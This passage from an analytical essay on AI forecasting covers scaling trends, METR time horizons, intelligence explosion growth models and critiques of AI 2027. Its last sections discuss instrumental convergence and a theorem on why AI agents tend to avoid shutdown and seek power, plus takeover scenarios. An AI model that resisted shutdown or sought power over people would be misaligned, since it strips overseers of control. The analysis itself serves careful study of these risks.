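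Compute has been less decisive than the four-step argument suggests. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so these models used less than five times as much. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have multiplied training compute by about thirty in three years. Step 2, read as a claim about ever larger training runs, was therefore not load-bearing for those models. The argument does not need this step if algorithms keep improving, but algorithms are harder to forecast than data centres, which companies must plan and pay for years ahead. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage might slow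 algorithmic progress too.

Some of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and they warn that careful selection of data may matter less for big models. If most of the gains did come from better text, they will continue only if AI-written text can take over, because people aren't writing another internet's worth. Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect a stall, but they didn't test synthetic text.

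The 2026 loss figures are the most striking evidence on this premise. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If compute grows steadily, a scaling law implies that the curve should flatten, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the reducible loss that remains. The curve steepened instead, so something other than steady growth in compute must have caused the acceleration.

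People disagree about what changed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is catching up, and extending it would be a mistake. The dates fit this reading fairly well. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the whole period since GPT-4, which is nearly twice the old rate but far below the new one. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

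According to the Swedish technology site Techkoll (2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how the analyst fits the trend. Techkoll also reports that neither METR's own capability index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number, bends at the same point. The loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a test score can rise without a fall in loss, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time.

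Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and found that three of the four sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that a reader who treats these as two successive accelerations of the whole field is counting one change twice. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves fitted each measure about equally well. Those curves give different forecasts, so the data alone can't justify picking one. The evidence makes continued growth over the next year or two probable, but it doesn't establish how fast that growth will be.

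### The trend in task length

METR's best-known chart avoids loss altogether. It rates each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Version 1.1 of the chart draws on 228 software tasks. For a given model, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are constants for that model. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5.

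GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached four hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). That is about six doublings in 32 months, or one about every five months. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. METR kept adding models to the chart until Claude Mythos in May 2026. By then the longest tasks, at about 30 hours, left little room above the best models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. They also warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

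Going from 30 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes six more doublings. That would take two years if each doubling takes four months, or three and a half years if each takes seven months. Extrapolations like this have persuaded many people that transformative AI is near, so the quality of the chart behind them matters.

METR's trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger engineers did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

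Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, ask whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results of 26 models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also note that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and had to use an expert's estimate instead. They don't challenge the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relationship should hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, as an extrapolation to a working year assumes it does.

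### From test scores to real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, which few jobs have. Nguyen and Fithian point to two attempts to apply the method to other kinds of tasks. METR found that, for questions about videos, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such tasks, a time horizon in hours has no clear meaning, whether or not AI is good at them.

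Even within software, an AI agent can pass a test without doing the job. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real faults to fix in open-source programs and runs tests on the results. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of such programs reviewed fixes that had passed and would have rejected roughly half. METR adds that agents might do better with the human feedback they would normally get at work.

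The gap probably has something to do with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had little early data for it. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

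These results don't disprove the bridge premise. Coding and mathematics are real work too, and in 2026 models went beyond benchmarks by solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The evidence supports the premise for work whose results are easy to check and leaves it open for the rest. Scaling laws don't measure how much of the economy is in each group.

### From peaks to floors

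A test score usually measures what a model can do under good conditions, but an employer also cares how badly it performs in ordinary use.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, shows how much a model's score can depend on the test setup. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, which ARC Prize verified, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, below the 79% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 100% score shows that AI can do this kind of reasoning, but 70.3% is the better guide for someone who plans to buy the model and use it as is.

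*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), from a team at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The team wrote them by building on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these problems than it did with text.

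Time horizons obscure the same gap. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, and b in METR's formula is 0.5, its 80% horizon is about 42 minutes and its 99% horizon is about half a minute. The 99% figure isn't reliable, because a few faulty tasks would distort that end of the curve, but it shows that a 50% horizon is little guide to dependable performance.

A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so retrying may not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. This consistency can be useful because a user can learn which tasks not to give the model, and for some purposes that is as good as reliability.

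The evidence for this bridge premise is mixed. Models' minimum performance is rising, and 86% is a respectable score on questions chosen to trip them up. But a business that removes human checks needs higher minimum performance than one that keeps them, so anyone arguing that AI will replace whole occupations has to state whether they assume those checks remain.

### The claim that scaling has hit a wall

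Sceptics also argue from scaling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and others have repeated the claim at most pauses since. They usually argue that progress in AI will stall because some input, such as text or compute, is running out or bringing smaller returns. The premise about smaller returns is often true. The power law implies it, since each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last. But the conclusion also depends on a hidden step, that developers' methods will stay fixed.

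The step from loss to ability can fail, as OpenAI's figures show. The company's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so people who said that its pretraining had stalled were close to the truth, though Raschka says that pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring. Over much of the same period, by Epoch AI's measures, capabilities grew faster than before, because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models compute for longer before answering. Sceptics and enthusiasts had both assumed that ability follows loss.

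Specific predictions have fared badly. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that pretraining had run its course and that the newer methods were levelling off too. The reader predicted a plateau by the end of 2025 unless another architectural breakthrough achieved scale. Most versions of the argument also assume that no such breakthrough will come, but they don't say so. Progress did not plateau. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test from ARC Prize, in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%.

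A stronger version of the sceptic's argument would have to show that gains from every route to better AI, including pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better data, are running out at about the same time. Physical limits could eventually cause this, since no one can keep doubling spending on chips and electricity for ever. But transformative AI could arrive first, so the sceptic also needs a premise about timing.

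The other side can't rely on its record either. Developers have overcome earlier obstacles, which is some evidence that they will overcome the next one, but the inference works only if they keep finding substitutes for whatever runs short. This is the same premise about future growth, and the successes since 2022 are a short record to extrapolate from.

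## From automated AI research to an intelligence explosion

Developers would be more likely to keep finding substitutes for whatever runs short if AI helped them search. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. People who expect one argue that AI will take over AI research, and that each improvement will then bring the next one sooner. Laboratories now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but whether progress would accelerate depends on another number, which nobody has measured well.

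### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

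Good's "unquestionably" relies on two unstated steps. The first is from "could" to "would", since a machine able to design its successor might not do so. The second is that the improvements stay large. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, its successor improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

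The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument premise by premise:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The qualification makes explicit the step from "could" to "would". Chalmers thought that active prevention or a lack of motivation would be the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

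Chalmers's version of Good's second hidden step is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the argument's most crucial assumption, and the shrinking series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% is his own example of how it might fail. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, but if superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it has to hold for 49 generations.

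He offers little support for this. He suggests that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He adds that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also shifts from intelligence to design ability, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

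A journal later published 26 contributions discussing the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### A growth model

A model from the economics of research replaces the vague word "proportionate" with quantities that people can try to estimate. Let A be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much research. Let R be research effort. The model is

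growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where the growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if additional researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

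growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition in terms of the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. An explosion requires r to be above 1. If growth is steady, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The table sets β to 1 and supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

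| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 128-fold improvement | Time to a 16,384-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 11 months | 40 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 7 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |

With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight months. Physical limits would prevent this, but the model doesn't include them. With r at 0.8, progress keeps slowing indefinitely. A difference of 0.4 in r therefore determines whether the model produces an explosion or the slowdown that critics of the explosion argument expect.

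Whether r is above or below 1 matters much less at the start. Even with r at 0.8, software improves more than a hundredfold in the first year, which could be enough to overwhelm a government or a safety team. That result comes mostly from the assumption that the first doubling takes a month. If it took six months, a 128-fold improvement would take about two and a half years with r at 1.2 and five and a half years with r at 0.8. So the argument for an explosion in the strict sense depends on r > 1, but most of the practical worries about one depend on the initial speed.

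Some early versions of the argument left out diminishing returns. Chalmers quotes a passage from 1996 in which Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the researchers experience it. Machines that think twice as fast would need only one calendar year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. This amounts to setting β to zero. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

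### Estimating r

The most detailed public estimate is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper considers what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while hardware stayed fixed.

One can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year. If research effort doubled every year, r would be 1.5. But their confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, which gives values of r from 2.4 down to 0.86. Uncertainty about efficiency alone therefore leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down, even without questioning the assumed growth in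 research effort.

Forethought relies on estimates from Epoch AI that measure effort by the number of researchers. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard problem in logic. Three of these four exceed 1, but Forethought considers all four less relevant to frontier AI than the vision result.

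Forethought then adjusts the figure. Improvements made after training multiply the gains from better training, so they might raise r by up to a factor of two. Entirely new capabilities, which efficiency measures don't fully capture, might raise it by another factor of two. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But past progress took place while hardware was growing, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

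Each of these adjustments is a judgment, and each can be larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1. The data also measure the compute needed to train vision systems, whereas the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run automated researchers. Forethought acknowledges all this and concludes only that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware is fixed and people don't prevent it. The central estimate of 1.4 doesn't show most of what this conclusion depends on.

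The initial speed is also a matter of judgment. Forethought reasons that the compute used to train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and before long millions. Its ballpark figure for the software doubling time after full automation is "a month or two", compared with about six months before. But the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

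A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), makes the initial speed-up a separate parameter and also models the distance to the limits of software. This is an improvement because it makes clear that r alone doesn't determine the outcome. But the follow-up is not independent evidence about r. Forethought acknowledges in it that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

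### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect growth of this kind. The hypothesis he attacks requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

His best-known reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Similarly, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort this required rose eighteenfold.

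As Thorstad points out, the effort behind each doubling in the chip figures was not constant. This refutes an assumption in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), that machine capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In the growth model, constant effort per doubling again means that β is zero. Bostrom used the assumption to support a model in which intelligence grows rapidly towards infinity.

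The same figures imply an r of about 5, well above 1. Chips doubled in performance every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for recent AI chips, but warns that they may be too high. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero. Predicting a fizzle also requires showing that productivity falls faster than the AI workforce grows, which Thorstad does not establish for software.

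His stronger point is that even if r exceeds 1 today, it has to stay there through many doublings, and accelerating growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a long record of accelerating growth, implied an infinite population by 2026. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows, but argues that human ability is unlikely to be near that limit, since people are merely the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. This makes it probable that software can improve at least somewhat beyond human level, but it doesn't show how quickly r would fall along the way.

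Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Transistor counts have risen 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But every 400 points of chess rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds.

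Chalmers had anticipated the difficulty, noting that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring research output, but it then needs a new bridge premise to show that more research would lead to superintelligence. Software that does a thousand times as much research on the same chips might consist of a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, who might not build a superintelligence. Chalmers makes a related point when he asks whether an explosion in one ability, such as programming, would bring other abilities with it.

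Part of the disagreement comes from the word "singularity". *Rebooting the singularity*, which defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, defines it as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. A few quick doublings could meet that definition, even if r then dropped below 1. The evidence about r gives this weaker hypothesis some real support, but gives much less to growth over many orders of magnitude, which Thorstad denies. Whether an argument for human extinction needs the stronger version is a separate question.

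### The work that AI doesn't speed up

So far the calculations have assumed that AI does all the research. If it does only part, the remainder limits the speed-up. When a fraction f of research time shrinks to nothing and the rest is unchanged, the same work takes 1 − f of the time it took before, so the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f)

If AI completely automates 80% of research time, research becomes at most five times as fast, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. Thorstad gives the same calculation for computer programs, where speeding up nine-tenths of the components without limit makes a program at most ten times as fast. Automating 99% of research time would raise the maximum to a hundred times. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks, which are probably the hardest.

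Forethought's scenario avoids this limit by definition, because it begins only when AI can do every research task. The definition is legitimate, but it places "when AI can automate AI research" much later than the phrase suggests. Even then, progress is still limited by the compute needed for experiments and the time needed to train new models.

AI researchers learn a great deal by running experiments, and a larger workforce on fixed hardware has no more chips to run them on. Suppose that in the growth model, research effort depends equally on labour and experimental compute, so that R = L^0.5 × C^0.5. If labour doubled every year, as supposed earlier, and experimental compute tripled every year (about 1.58 doublings), then research effort grew by 1.29 doublings a year. Dividing the 1.5 yearly doublings of software by this figure gives an r of 1.16.

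If the stock of chips stops growing, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only half a doubling. The returns that matter for the feedback loop then fall to half of 1.16, or 0.58, and progress slows. The estimate from the same historical data was 1.5 when researchers were the only input. The result depends on whether the model also counts chips as an input, a choice that most summaries of the debate don't mention.

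Forethought's main reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments. In the example, this brings the value back to 1.16, and the explosion happens after all. The reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, because one such run still occupies the same share of the chips. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, which is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. But it also concedes that past researchers may have made easy discoveries each time hardware made a new scale possible, which would stop happening if hardware were fixed.

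There is a little evidence that compute is already scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons. Within a week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. This shows that compute is valuable, but not that it is the main limit on progress. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

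Training time could also slow the loop, since pretraining a frontier model can take months. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as the gains keep coming and developers accept somewhat weaker models to get them sooner.

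### A conclusion built into a curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how an argument can depend on the shape of a curve. It describes an intelligence explosion beginning in 2027, a date its authors supported with a forecasting model. None of them gave 2027 as a median forecast, the year by which an explosion was as likely as not, but they argued that it was plausible. Part of the model extrapolated the time horizons of AI systems and gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

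Suppose the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

On a superexponential curve, the starting point has little effect on the forecast. A system with a one-hour horizon needs 11 doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. On an ordinary exponential curve this takes 55 months, and a system that starts at one minute needs about 30 months more. On the superexponential curve the two systems take about 34 and 42 months. Starting with a horizon sixty times shorter delays the result by only about seven months, so the forecast depends mainly on the assumed 10% and little on evidence about present systems.

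titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked this part of the model among others. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, argued that the reasons given for the superexponential curve were conceptually flawed and that the model left out many important variables. The critique objected most to people making life decisions on the strength of such a model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, reports that its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

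Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, released an updated model in June 2025 that addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most still stood. In their reply, he and his co-authors conceded that the model was imperfect but defended it as the "least bad" one available. They said publishing it let others see where the dates came from and build something better. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

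Openness is a good defence, since nobody could have found the problem in a forecast without a model. But if every available model is poor, even the least bad one doesn't make a forecast reliable. It is also reasonable to expect some acceleration, because AI may speed up its own development and time horizons have lately doubled faster than METR first estimated. These reasons support a curve that steepens for a while, but not one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A forecaster who wants that curve has to argue separately for something like r > 1.

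### What laboratories reported in 2026

AI laboratories have begun to publish data on how much of their research AI does. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent running) for every human workday. The company also announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

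OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

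Automation is progressing rapidly, but the implied speed-up is modest so far. If all research consisted of such tasks, and agents did 46% of it instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a maximum speed-up of 1/0.54, or about 1.9 times. Real research also includes choosing problems and judging results, and in OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

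Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment.

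In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than an intelligence explosion.

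Both statements can be true in the growth model. If improvements are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady. AI could be a major factor by supplying much of that extra effort, without making the index rise any faster. For the same reason, a steady index doesn't prove that r is below 1, since humans may still be doing most of the research in the loop.

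Success on research tasks doesn't measure r either. It shows how far AI can replace human effort, which determines whether R will rise with A, whereas r describes how much software improves when R rises. Agents could complete every task that researchers give them, and progress would still slow down if each doubling of their output improved software by only half a doubling. And r could be 2 in a laboratory whose agents fail most of their tasks. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and they delegate harder ones as agents improve.

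Outsiders also cannot work out r from how much the models improve. OpenAI says that its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 as they adopted agents, but also that its compute grew significantly. Either or both could explain the extra experiments and the faster fall in pretraining loss that year. To estimate r for a feedback loop on fixed hardware, a laboratory would have to hold compute constant, vary the amount of human and AI labour, and record how much more efficient the software became over several doublings.

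*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for targeted tests of roughly this kind. It describes the existing evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models poorly specified. One reader replied that it would be better to study what prevents AI from doing the remaining research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning continually. That would help to show when the loop could close, but not whether it would accelerate afterward. Laboratories can investigate acceleration before full automation, since r already governs how much they gain from adding researchers.

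## From having goals to seeking power

An AI that far surpassed people at research could do a great deal of harm, but that doesn't mean it would try to. The gorilla argument had the same gap. Arguments for catastrophe usually fill this gap with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and survival. For example, a machine that runs a railway and one that proves theorems would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

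Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012. Bostrom argues that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may therefore not pursue something that would help it achieve some of them.

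### From useful to decisive

To get from "power is useful for most goals" to "advanced AI will try to disempower humanity", an arguer needs at least four more premises:

- Long-run goals. The system cares about what happens well after its current task ends.
- Pursuit. The system goes after what is useful, all things considered, and nothing else it values holds it back.
- Decisive power. The system doesn't settle for a limited amount of power but seeks control over humanity.
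- Typical goals. The goals that training produces resemble the "most goals" for which power is useful.

A system that cares only about answering the current question gains little from owning a power station, so the argument is much weaker without long-run goals. The premise about decisive power is also demanding. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad points out that several recent writers on AI risk define instrumental convergence in terms of usefulness alone, so the other premises need a separate argument. He is criticizing Joseph Carlsmith's case for existential risk, which includes the premise that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways and assigns that premise its own probability.

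Whether an agent would seek decisive power also depends on its chances of getting it. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a website that maps the debate, notes that Bostrom's argument assumes a singleton, a single agent powerful enough to suppress all competition. A singleton is plausible if one project improves so fast that nobody else can keep up. If growth is slower, several systems may reach superintelligence together, and an agent that would probably lose a fight has a reason to bargain instead. This version of the argument therefore needs the more extreme kind of intelligence explosion, for which the evidence is weakest. A defender can reply that several AIs might cooperate against people, but this reply needs a premise about how well they would cooperate.

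### A theorem about shutdown

Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to prove part of the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, presented at a conference in 2021). They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

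Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. All four outcomes are permanent. Nobody knows what the agent values, so the modeller draws the four rewards independently from the same distribution. Each outcome therefore has a one in four chance of being the best. The agent shuts down only if shutdown is the best outcome, so continuing is optimal in three cases out of four. With n outcomes on the continuing side, the probability that continuing is optimal is n/(n + 1). The agent avoids shutdown because most of the outcomes lie elsewhere, so the result doesn't require it to fear death.

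Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy earns starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. The state in which the agent can still choose among three outcomes has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

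The theorems don't require the rewards to be drawn independently. They apply to any set of rewards and cover the ways of shuffling them among the outcomes. If the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. The 10 falls on shutdown in six of these and on a continuing outcome in the other 18, which again gives three to one. So when Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards.

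They then conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. An agent with γ close to 1 values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, so this technical condition is the premise about long-run goals expressed as a parameter.

### When training favours an outcome

Developers don't draw rewards at random. Suppose the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but training adds a bonus b to the reward for shutdown. For b between 0 and 1, the probability that continuing is optimal is

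3/4 − b + b⁴/4

A negative bonus is a penalty, for which the formula is slightly different.

| Bonus for shutdown | Probability that continuing is optimal |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 98% |
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0% |

Training can make a system more or less likely to resist shutdown. Developers may reward it for accepting shutdown, but they also reward it for finishing tasks, which it can't do once it is switched off. We can't tell which effect is larger by counting outcomes.

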